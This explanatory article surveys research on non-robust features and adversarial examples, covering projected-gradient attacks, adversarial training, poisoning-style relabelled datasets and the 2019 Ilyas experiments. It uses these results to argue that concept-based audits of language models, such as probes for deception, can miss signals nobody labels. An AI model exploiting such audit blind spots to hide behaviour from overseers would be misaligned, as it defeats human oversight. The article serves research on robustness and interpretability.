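# Non-robust predictive features and the limits of auditing AI models by human concepts

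## What non-robust features and concept-based audits are

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, such as "dog" and "cat". Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too slight for people to notice can switch the answer of even a very accurate classifier. In his talk *Are All Features Created Equal?*, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry illustrates this by adding a faint pattern that looks meaningless to people to a photograph of a dog. People still see a dog in the altered photograph, but the classifier labels it a cat.

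What in the altered photograph made the classifier answer "cat"? Would an auditor find it by searching the classifier's inner workings for things people have words for, such as ears or whiskers? The same problem arises when auditors examine language models, the programs behind chatbots, for a familiar concept such as deception, because a model could in principle act on a signal that no auditor is looking for.

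### Classifiers and how people fool them

A classifier is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers train it on pictures with correct labels, the training data, by adjusting the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They then count its errors on test data, which are pictures from the same source that were not used in training. The classifier computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer. Researchers can record these numbers, called its internal activity, for any picture and can also alter them.

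This procedure does not favour the cues that people use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more useful to a classifier than any other signal that predicts the label equally well.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Random changes seldom work, so attackers use the model to find one that does. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes the standard method, projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how to change each pixel's value to make the wrong label more likely, changes all the pixels by a small step in those directions, and repeats. If the image ends up more than a set distance from the original, the attacker brings it back to that limit.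 In one of Nakkiran's setups, the attack took ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the range from dark to bright.

An adversarial example built against one model often fools another model that was trained separately, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and measured transfer on handwritten digits. They altered the digits until one small network got every one wrong, then gave them to a network of a different size. The second network had made no errors on the original digits but misclassified 20.3% of the altered ones, whereas random noise of greater average size caused it no errors. When they swapped the roles of the two networks, the error rate was only 6.6%, so transfer can be quite uneven.

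The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and adjust its weights so that it also labels the attacked pictures correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried an early version on a network that had misread 89.4% of adversarially altered digits, and the error fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped (the error was 86.2% in one control and 90.4% in another), which suggests that the benefit came from the direction of the changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later reported that networks trained against one attack, projected gradient descent, also resist a wide range of others.

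### What researchers thought before 2019

Early explanations treated adversarial examples as defects. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "blind spots" and as low-probability "pockets" in the space of possible pictures that random sampling hardly ever hits. In support, they reported that a network still classified 51% of digits correctly when heavy random noise made them barely readable to people, but got none of the adversarial digits right, even though those looked far cleaner. Describing the errors as pockets doesn't explain why a network has them. Researchers at the time speculated that deep networks are too nonlinear, meaning that their output can jump erratically between neighbouring inputs.

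Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the reverse, that networks are too linear. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker can change the total by $\epsilon m n$ by shifting every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Shifting each by 0.01 in this way, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the total by about 31 times the average weight, although no single number changes visibly. Random noise has no such effect because its ups and downs largely cancel.

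They used this idea to build a one-step attack that made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of altered digits. The changes were visible, at a quarter of the pixel range, but people could still read the digits easily. The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence that linearity matters. But as Ilyas and colleagues later objected, linearity cannot be the whole explanation, because some adversarial examples work where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

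A later paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), attributed adversarial examples to high dimension itself. Instead of images, it used an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a directed search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

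They also proved a limit that holds for any model on this task. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions this comes to roughly 0.10. On this view a small ordinary error rate is enough to put an error close to nearly everything. Whether photographs behave like spheres is another matter, and Gilmer and colleagues left it open. Ilyas and colleagues doubted that geometry of this sort could fully explain the situation in practice, since developers do manage to train reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections.

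None of these accounts requires the faint pattern added to the dog to have anything to do with cats. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that it often does, and supported this with experiments in which classifiers learned from such patterns. In their account, a feature is a quantity computed from an input, or from a model's internal activity, that the model can use to produce its output. A useful feature correlates with the correct label on the data in question. It is robust if the correlation survives every small change an adversary is allowed to make, and non-robust if an allowed change can remove or reverse the correlation. In these terms, the altered photograph keeps the robust features of a dog and has gained the non-robust features of a cat.

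### Instruments for looking inside a model

Auditors of language models mostly study the models' internal activity, commonly with three tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained on that activity to detect a labelled property. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the model on sentences that people have marked true or false, record the activity, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it.

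A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary, and it needs no labels at the start. It is used because single neurons, the individual units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions that interfere with one another. Ideally, each dictionary component responds to only one thing.

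Steering is an intervention in which researchers add or strengthen a direction in a model's internal activity while it runs, then check whether the output changes as they expected. If a component is labelled "legal clauses", strengthening it should push the text towards legal language. If it doesn't, researchers have reason to doubt the label.

### The steps of a concept-based audit

A concept-based audit examines a model by starting from human concepts, or by accepting only findings that people can label with them. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a language model deceives its users begins by choosing concepts such as deception, and perhaps flattery or concealment. A feature for which people have no concept can't be on that list, so the audit excludes it from the start. Feldhus and Kopf raise the same objection to early probing work, whose fixed sets of concepts could miss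 novel representations that a model had learned.

The auditor then collects labelled examples, here texts that people have marked as deceptive or honest. This step filters out unfamiliar signals because annotators can mark only what they recognise. Research on concepts in language models has relied on datasets such as beer and hotel reviews with labelled aspects, and Feldhus and Kopf observe that these datasets exclude concepts that are not obvious to a human observer. Even an auditor who suspected an unfamiliar signal would have nobody who could label examples of it.

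How an audit handles an unfamiliar feature depends on the tool. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, so it misses an unfamiliar feature unrelated to the labels. A feature that happens to accompany the labels is arguably worse, since the probe may pick it up and the auditor will take it for the labelled concept, such as "deception". A sparse autoencoder does better because a component that matches no human concept is still in its dictionary, but that component can be mislabelled. In the common procedure, another language model reads the passages that activate a component most strongly and describes what they share, such as "references to the 1980s". Feldhus and Kopf report that these descriptions are often too broad or generic. A strange component can therefore get an ordinary name, which gives the auditor no particular reason to look at it again.

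The auditor then checks whether the chosen concepts are active on new inputs, possibly using steering as a further test, and writes the report. Components without a label go unchecked at this stage unless the auditor deliberately examines them. The report may include them as an unexplained remainder or leave them out. A clean report means that the auditor did not detect the listed concepts. How much else can happen in a model that passes is an empirical question, and audits with answers known in advance offer some evidence about it.

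If an auditor applied this procedure to the photograph, a probe for "cat" in the classifier's last layers would probably fire, since the classifier is about to output "cat". Probes for whiskers or a cat's ears might find nothing. The auditor would then know the classifier's conclusion but not the signal that led to it.

### Features that people miss, cannot name or cannot describe

People can lack access to a feature in different ways, each with a different remedy. An imperceptible feature is one that people do not notice under ordinary viewing or reading. The standard example is the faint pattern in the dog photograph. MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?* quotes Andrew Ilyas's view that the only special thing about such features is that "we as humans are not sensitive to them".

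An unnamed feature is one that people can notice or learn but have no established word for. Szegedy and colleagues found a unit in a digit-reading network that responded to a round stroke at the top of the digit or a straight stroke at the bottom. Anyone can see these strokes and could learn to sort digits by them, but there is no word for the combination, so people have to describe it with a clumsy phrase.

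An untranslatable feature would be one for which no usable description exists, even after sustained effort. Researchers have no agreed example and dispute whether trained models contain any. A candidate might be a component of a language model that reliably affects the next word, even though every description people write of it fails on new text. This wouldn't prove that the feature is untranslatable, because a better method or more patience might still produce a description that works.

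Amplifying a pattern can make it visible without making it understandable. Goodfellow and colleagues studied a simple classifier that told threes from sevens. The most damaging pattern raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. When they printed this pattern at full strength, it was clearly visible, but a human observer could not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

A feature can be non-robust and still be understandable to humans. The abstract by Ilyas and colleagues describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but incomprehensibility doesn't follow from brittleness. Non-robustness depends on how a small change to the input affects the feature's correlation with the label, and the definition doesn't refer to a human observer. Human perception matters only when researchers choose which changes count as small, typically so that people won't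 notice them. An unnoticeable change can still act on a familiar feature. In Nakkiran's example, an attacker alters a picture of a dog to push a model towards the label "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack plausibly makes the whole picture slightly bluer. People wouldn't see the tint, even though blue is a familiar concept.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case, in which a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass a frog. Whether that feature is robust depends on how the classifier computes it. A faint change to the image cannot turn a meadow brown, but it could push the average greenness across the classifier's threshold if it was already close.

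A feature can also be robust without having a name. A faint change is unlikely to erase a pen stroke, so the unnamed stroke feature is probably robust, though it has no ready label. An audit can also miss features that people do have words for. Mądry cites a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and an auditor working from a list of medical concepts might well not include rulers. He also reports that adversarially trained models tend to respond to images in ways that look more like human perception, but this doesn't guarantee that people would recognise every feature left in such a model.

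## How a signal can predict well and still be easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define robust and non-robust features mathematically for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other.

### The definitions

In this framework a feature is any function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a single number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. Each feature has mean zero and variance one over the data. Without that convention, anyone could make a feature look more predictive by multiplying it by ten. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for a positive number $\rho$, if

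$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled inputs. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means that the feature mostly points to the right class. The highest possible value is 1.

The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for a positive number $\gamma$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

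Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make to $x$, and "inf" is the lowest value any of them produces. The formula takes the worst case before averaging, so the adversary can choose a different change for each input.

A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. Its average usefulness under worst-case attack must therefore be negative, so a feature still counts as robust if attacks weaken it without making that average negative. For more than two classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if the attack makes it correlate with a different class.

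### Why ordinary training treats the two kinds alike

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the activities of the last layer before the output. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big].$$

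Raising $w_f$ by a small amount lowers this loss by that amount times $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$, which is the feature's usefulness. The calculation doesn't involve robustness, so training rewards a fragile feature as much as a robust one of equal usefulness. The losses developers use in practice are more complicated, but they also depend only on the unaltered inputs.

Adversarial training minimises a different quantity,

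$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss on a single example. With only one feature in the classifier, the reward for raising its weight is now its worst-case usefulness, and if that is negative, training pushes the weight down. With several features, the adversary has to find one change that does the most damage overall, and it spends most of its budget where the weighted sum is most sensitive.

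### A worked example with two signals

Suppose a classifier receives two independent, normally distributed measurements of each object, whose label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The first, $x_1$, has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. The second, $x_2$, has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. If the classifier guesses $y$ from the sign of one measurement, its accuracy is $\Phi(|\text{mean}|/\text{standard deviation})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The accuracy is $\Phi(1)\approx 84\%$ for $x_1$ and $\Phi(2)\approx 98\%$ for $x_2$.

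The best combination weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are $1/1=1$ and $0.1/0.0025=40$. The score $x_1+40x_2$ averages $5y$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.24$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(2.24)\approx 98.7\%$.

An adversary who can move the point $(x_1,x_2)$ by 0.2 in any direction does the most damage by moving it parallel to the weight vector, which shifts the score by $0.2\times\sqrt{1^2+40^2}\approx 8.0$. The average score for the correct class then falls from 5 to about $-3$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3.0/2.24)\approx 9\%$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is still $\Phi(0.8)\approx 79\%$ accurate under an attack of the same size.

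Nine per cent is much worse than tossing a coin because the adversary has reversed the second signal rather than just erased it. A shift of 0.2 moves $x_2$ from its usual value in one class, 0.1, to its usual value in the other, $-0.1$. Under the definitions, and after scaling, the usefulness of $x_1$ falls from 0.71 to 0.57 under attack, while that of $x_2$ falls from 0.89 to $-0.89$. Whether $x_2$ counts as robust depends on how far the adversary can move the input. If the limit were only 0.05, $x_2$ would keep a usefulness of 0.45 and count as robust.

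For normally distributed classes, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) gives an exact method for deciding how much weight to keep on a feature such as $x_2$. The method moves the two class centres towards each other, within the adversary's budget, to make them as hard as possible to tell apart, and then uses the ordinary best classifier for the moved centres. In this example, it cuts the weight on $x_2$ from 40 to about 0.57.

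| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy when the adversary may move the input by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 84% | 79% |
| $x_2$ alone | 98% | 2% |
| $x_1+40x_2$, best on ordinary inputs | 98.7% | 9% |
| $x_1+0.57x_2$, best under attack | 85% | 80% |

In this example, $x_2$ contributes four of the five points in the ordinary best classifier's average score. An auditor given an explanation that showed only $x_1$, because people could understand it, would miss most of what decided the answer. Ilyas and colleagues object to interpretability methods that force explanations to look sensible, because such methods can hide features the model relies on.

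### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The fragile signal in a picture can also be a pool of very weak features instead of one precise measurement. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), on which the 2019 framework builds, gives a model of this. One robust feature matches the label $y$ 95% of the time, and each of $d$ other features has mean $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, but the average of all the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary can reverse this signal by shifting each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label.

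They proved that in this setting no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. After the attack, an input whose robust feature is correct looks just like an ordinary input from the other class whose robust feature is wrong, so a classifier can get the first right only by getting the second wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong robust feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misjudge at most a fifth of them, so it resists the attack on at most a fifth of the remaining 95%, or 19% of inputs. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself.

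On real handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas a robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the well-correlated pixels.

For two Gaussian classes, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proved that the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one only under a symmetry condition that real data would hardly ever meet. For models whose loss is linear in the features, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the non-robust features. The trade-off is not inevitable, however. Ilyas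 and colleagues give an artificial data set on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

### The two-Gaussian model

Their main theoretical model generalises the two-signal example. Each class is a normally distributed cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. One class is centred at $\mu_*$ and the other at $-\mu_*$, and both have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates the centre $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies each point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the example above, this rule gives the weights (1, 40).

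The covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations instead of raw units. A step of 0.2 is 0.2 standard deviations along $x_1$ but 4 standard deviations along $x_2$. The adversary's budget limits ordinary straight-line distance, which is the same for both steps. The adversary can therefore make a change that is small in straight-line distance but large in Mahalanobis distance. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction along which the two distances differ in this way.

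The first theorem puts a number on the disagreement. It lets the adversary make any change but charges a penalty for size, at a price $C$. If $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the data in direction $i$, the attack raises the loss of the ordinarily trained model, up to a constant factor, by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-1\right].$$

With variances of 1 and 0.0025, as in the example, and $C=800$, the $x_1$ direction adds 0.0025 to this sum and the $x_2$ direction adds 3. If the same total variance were split equally between the two directions, the sum would be about 0.01. The theorem states that an equal split always gives the lowest vulnerability.

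The second theorem describes what robust training learns. The estimated centre stays correct, but the estimated covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has equal spread in all directions, and $\lambda$ shrinks as the adversary's budget grows. A larger budget thus mixes in more of the identity. With a budget of 0.025, the standard deviation that the learner assigns to $x_2$ rises from 0.05 to about 0.075, while that of $x_1$ barely moves from 1. The weights change from (1, 40) to about (1, 18). In effect the learner treats the fragile measurement as noisier than it really is.

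A third theorem concerns the gradient of a classifier with respect to its input, which shows how strongly each input number affects the output. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, whereas those of adversarially trained ones follow edges and other visible parts of the object. In the two-Gaussian model, the gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and the difference between the classes lies along $\mu$. The two directions coincide if all variances are equal. Unequal variances turn the gradient towards the low-variance directions, and in the worked example it is at 83 degrees to the class difference.

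Robust training evens out the variances, which reduces the largest angle that any choice of $\mu$ can produce. For the variances in the example and a budget of 0.025, that angle falls from about 84 to 81 degrees. This fits only loosely with what Tsipras's team saw, because the theorem covers only the worst case, and a gradient that follows the class difference makes sense to people only if the difference itself does.

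### How far the theorems reach

The proofs assume Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and an adversary whose changes are measured by straight-line distance. The second theorem also holds only when the adversary's budget, the limit on the size of its changes, is below some unspecified threshold. That budget limits the average change rather than the change to each input, but this difference becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows.

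The adversary in this model tries to raise the likelihood loss, not to cause a wrong answer. Its best move is to push an input further from the centre of its own class in the direction it already deviates, which may be away from the other class. The robustly learned classifier therefore need not be the most accurate one under attack. In the worked example, under attack with a budget of 0.025, the original weights (1, 40) are 96.3% accurate and the robustly learned weights only 95.9%. The exact recipe gives weights of roughly (1, 30) and an accuracy of 96.4%. The differences are small, but they show that the theorem explains the direction in which robust training moves a classifier better than it explains the resulting accuracy.

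The theorems also don't establish that photographs contain useful non-robust features, or that a deep network would learn them. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some of these features might be learnable only by certain network designs. The features in the Gaussian model are already directions in the input, whereas a deep network has to construct its own.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analyze a model somewhat closer to real networks. They point out that in earlier analyses of linear classifiers on Gaussian data, ordinary training could reach a robust solution, which doesn't match practice. Their model is a two-layer convolutional network, a simple version of the networks that classify photographs. Its inputs are divided into patches, a few of which carry a strong robust feature, while many carry a weak non-robust one. They prove that ordinary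 training then learns mainly the non-robust features, and that the trained network classifies nearly all ordinary inputs correctly but misclassifies nearly all inputs under attack.

This happens because, early in training, a feature's growth depends on its strength in each patch, raised to a power and summed over the patches. In the simulation, one patch had a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches each had a non-robust feature of strength 1. With a power of three, the sum was 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust feature grew faster. Adversarial training also learned the non-robust feature first, but the attacks eventually stopped its growth, and the robust feature started to catch up after about 150 rounds.

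This result explains more about how training produces fragile features than the Gaussian theorems do. It still depends on the assumption that the non-robust signals are plentiful enough to outweigh the robust ones, and Li and Li leave deeper networks to future work. Nobody has a list of the robust and non-robust features in real pictures to check such assumptions against, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data with both kinds built in and describes the data as an approximation.

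### Goh's objection to the definition

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in real pictures using a linear function of the pixels. He took the trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and split their variation into separate directions, from coarse patterns to fine, high-frequency ones. The fine patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile.

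Goh found two ways to build such features by combining directions. One was to add up many fragile directions, each with the sign that agrees with the label, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. This mixture also satisfies the definition, which he regarded as a flaw.

Suppose the worked example has a third measurement, $x_3$, which averages zero in both classes with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it carries no information about the label. The combination $x_1+10x_3$ is right about 81% of the time and has a usefulness of 0.67. A change of 0.2, nearly all of it in $x_3$, lowers the usefulness to $-0.67$. The combination is formally a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from $x_1$ and nearly all of its fragility comes from $x_3$. If every non-robust feature were like this, adversarial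 examples would exploit noise attached to familiar signals, and there would be no hidden predictive signal to find.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such mixtures but replied that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. They altered pictures so that a classifier assigned them to a wrong class, labeled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on them. An attack on a mixed feature would change the useless part and leave the robust part, which would still indicate the original class. The new classifier would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures, but it did not fail.

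Goh had already granted that the experiments distinguish a hidden signal from a contaminated familiar one, which surprised him. He called finding a definition that does the same an open problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses the 2019 definitions, which cannot separate the two, so the case for hidden signals depends on the experiments.

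## The 2019 experiments that trained classifiers on imperceptible signals

Because researchers cannot delete the robust signals from a photograph by hand, Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to alter training pictures so that, as far as possible, only one kind of signal still went with the label. They then trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs.

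The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, cat and insect. The main network was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design with fifty layers. Attacks could move a CIFAR-10 picture a straight-line distance of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers, shifts each by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

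### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features

The first experiment tested whether ordinary training produces a robust classifier once the fragile signals are no longer useful. Ilyas and colleagues first adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and treated the values in the layer before its output as its features.

For each training picture, say a dog, the researchers drew another training picture at random, perhaps a ship. They changed the ship picture's pixels over 1,000 steps to bring the robust network's last-layer numbers for the ship picture as close as possible to those for the dog, with no limit on how much the picture could change. They then labelled the result "dog".

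The unrelated starting picture is meant to make the fragile signals useless for predicting the label. A feature that the robust network ignores should keep the value it had in the ship picture, which was chosen without regard to the label. This assumes that the pixel changes don't alter such features, which the team couldn't enforce because they had no access to features outside the network.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt, or "robustified", pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the guide instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures.

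| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Under the smaller attack, changing only the training pictures raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control shows that rebuilding pictures does not produce robustness alone. The control pictures tended to look like their starting pictures, so a person would see something like a ship labelled "dog". Yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

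Two further checks support the result. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robustified network's accuracy by no more than two points. Networks of other designs gave the same results when trained on the rebuilt pictures, so the pictures did not just encode the first network's weights.

The robustified network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Against the smaller attack, it was 77% accurate on its own training pictures, 62% on rebuilt versions of the test pictures and 48% on the real test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to imperfect generalisation and partly to the difference between rebuilt pictures and real ones.

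A replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* used an attacker who could change every pixel value by up to a set amount. At 3/255, the robustified network was 42.2% accurate and the adversarially trained one 83.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. The larger attack can move a picture about 1.7 in straight-line distance, more than three times the limit in the 2019 tests, so the drop to 2.0% does not contradict the earlier results.

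To see what these attacks changed, the replication then compared the attacked network with four others trained on the same robustified pictures from different starting weights. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks left the other networks' answers nearly unchanged, so most of the attacks changed signals that the networks shared. When the robustified network guided a second round of rebuilding, the new pictures mostly resembled their starting pictures, as in the 2019 control.

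Fragile features had apparently come back. The paper's explanation is that a set of pictures does not determine which features a network computes from it, and that robust features can contain useful fragile ones. If so, the 2019 procedure weakened the fragile signals in CIFAR-10 without removing them.

### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make only the fragile signals useful for predicting the label. They drew a new label at random for each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set. If a photograph showed a dog and its new label was "cat", they altered it with 100 steps of projected gradient descent so that an ordinary trained ResNet-50 classified it as a cat. They kept the altered picture within a distance of 0.5 of the original, so a person would still see the same dog. They then stored it with the label "cat".

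A new network was then trained only on these pairs and tested on unaltered photographs with their true labels. To recognise a cat in the test, it had to have learned about cats mostly from pictures of dogs, ships and frogs labelled "cat". Because the labels were drawn at random, about one picture in ten kept its true label. But every kind of picture received every label equally often, so the visible content did not help to predict the label.

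In a second version, the new label was always the next class on the list. On CIFAR-10, this meant that images of deer were labeled "dog" and images of dogs were labeled "frog". Visible content therefore predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that learned from shapes would label an unaltered test image of a dog "frog". To label it "dog", the network must use the faint signal that the attack added to the deer images.

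The fixed rule also removes a weakness of the random version. An attack on a randomly labelled picture can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network might learn from that trace. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines this possibility. Engstrom and colleagues explain that with fixed labels, the robust features still indicate the original class after the attack, so learning from them would lower the test score.

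The table shows accuracy on untouched test pictures, with the 2026 replication in the last column.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Attacked pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Attacked pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so even the lowest figure in the table is well above chance. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because the classes are very uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories, so if the test pictures are spread evenly over those categories, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. However, the fixed-label network could not have learned to do this in training, because every dog picture it saw was labeled as something else.

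Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the fixed-label network's predictions followed the visible content. They scored it on CIFAR-10 again, this time counting the next class on the list as correct, and it got 16.2%. Its predictions therefore followed the faint signal more than twice as often as the visible content.

As a control, they then built the same kind of data by attacking an adversarially trained network. Changes of this size seldom alter such a network's prediction, so they add little of the fragile signal. A new classifier trained on the fixed-label version of this data matched only 5.8% of the true labels but 65.5% of the shifted ones, so it had learned the wrong rule from the shapes. This is good evidence that the fragile signal, not a side effect of relabelling, produced the 43.7%. With random labels, the control still reached 25.2%, which is consistent with the worry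 about traces of robust features.

To guard against a lucky fit to one test set, the team also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately built set of images. The fixed-label network scored 44% and the random-label network 55%.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a stranger version, in which the training set contained no pictures of cats. Pictures of another class were attacked towards "cat" and labelled "cat", and the trained network could recognise untouched cats. It failed on frogs, because the pictures labelled "frog" would have been attacked pictures of cats, which were missing. It tended to call frogs trucks, the label that the attacked pictures of frogs had in training. A network can evidently learn both the faint signal and the visible content from the same data.

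All these results come from convolutional networks. The 2026 replication again used a ResNet-50, so it confirms the effect for the original design but does not show how well a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutional layers, would learn from such data.

### Five architectures and transfer

If two networks learn similar fragile features from the same kind of data, an attack built on one should also work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, using five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-label pictures made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on unmodified test pictures. Separately, they trained each design on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples built against the ResNet-50 fooled the resulting network.

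The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the mislabelled pictures. The same pattern appeared when a transfer counted only if the second network gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The stricter count matters because two networks could both fail on an altered picture for unrelated reasons, but they are less likely to both label a dog as a cat by accident.

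The result is a correlation across only five designs, and a design that resembles the ResNet-50 in some other way might do well on both measures for that reason. The best additional support comes from adversarial examples that Nakkiran built so that they would not transfer. Networks could not learn a good classifier from them, and Engstrom and colleagues report that this data set falls on the same trend line as the five designs.

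### How wrong labels can teach the right classes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that this kind of learning does not need the perturbations. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 63.1% accuracy, ran it on the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, he used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

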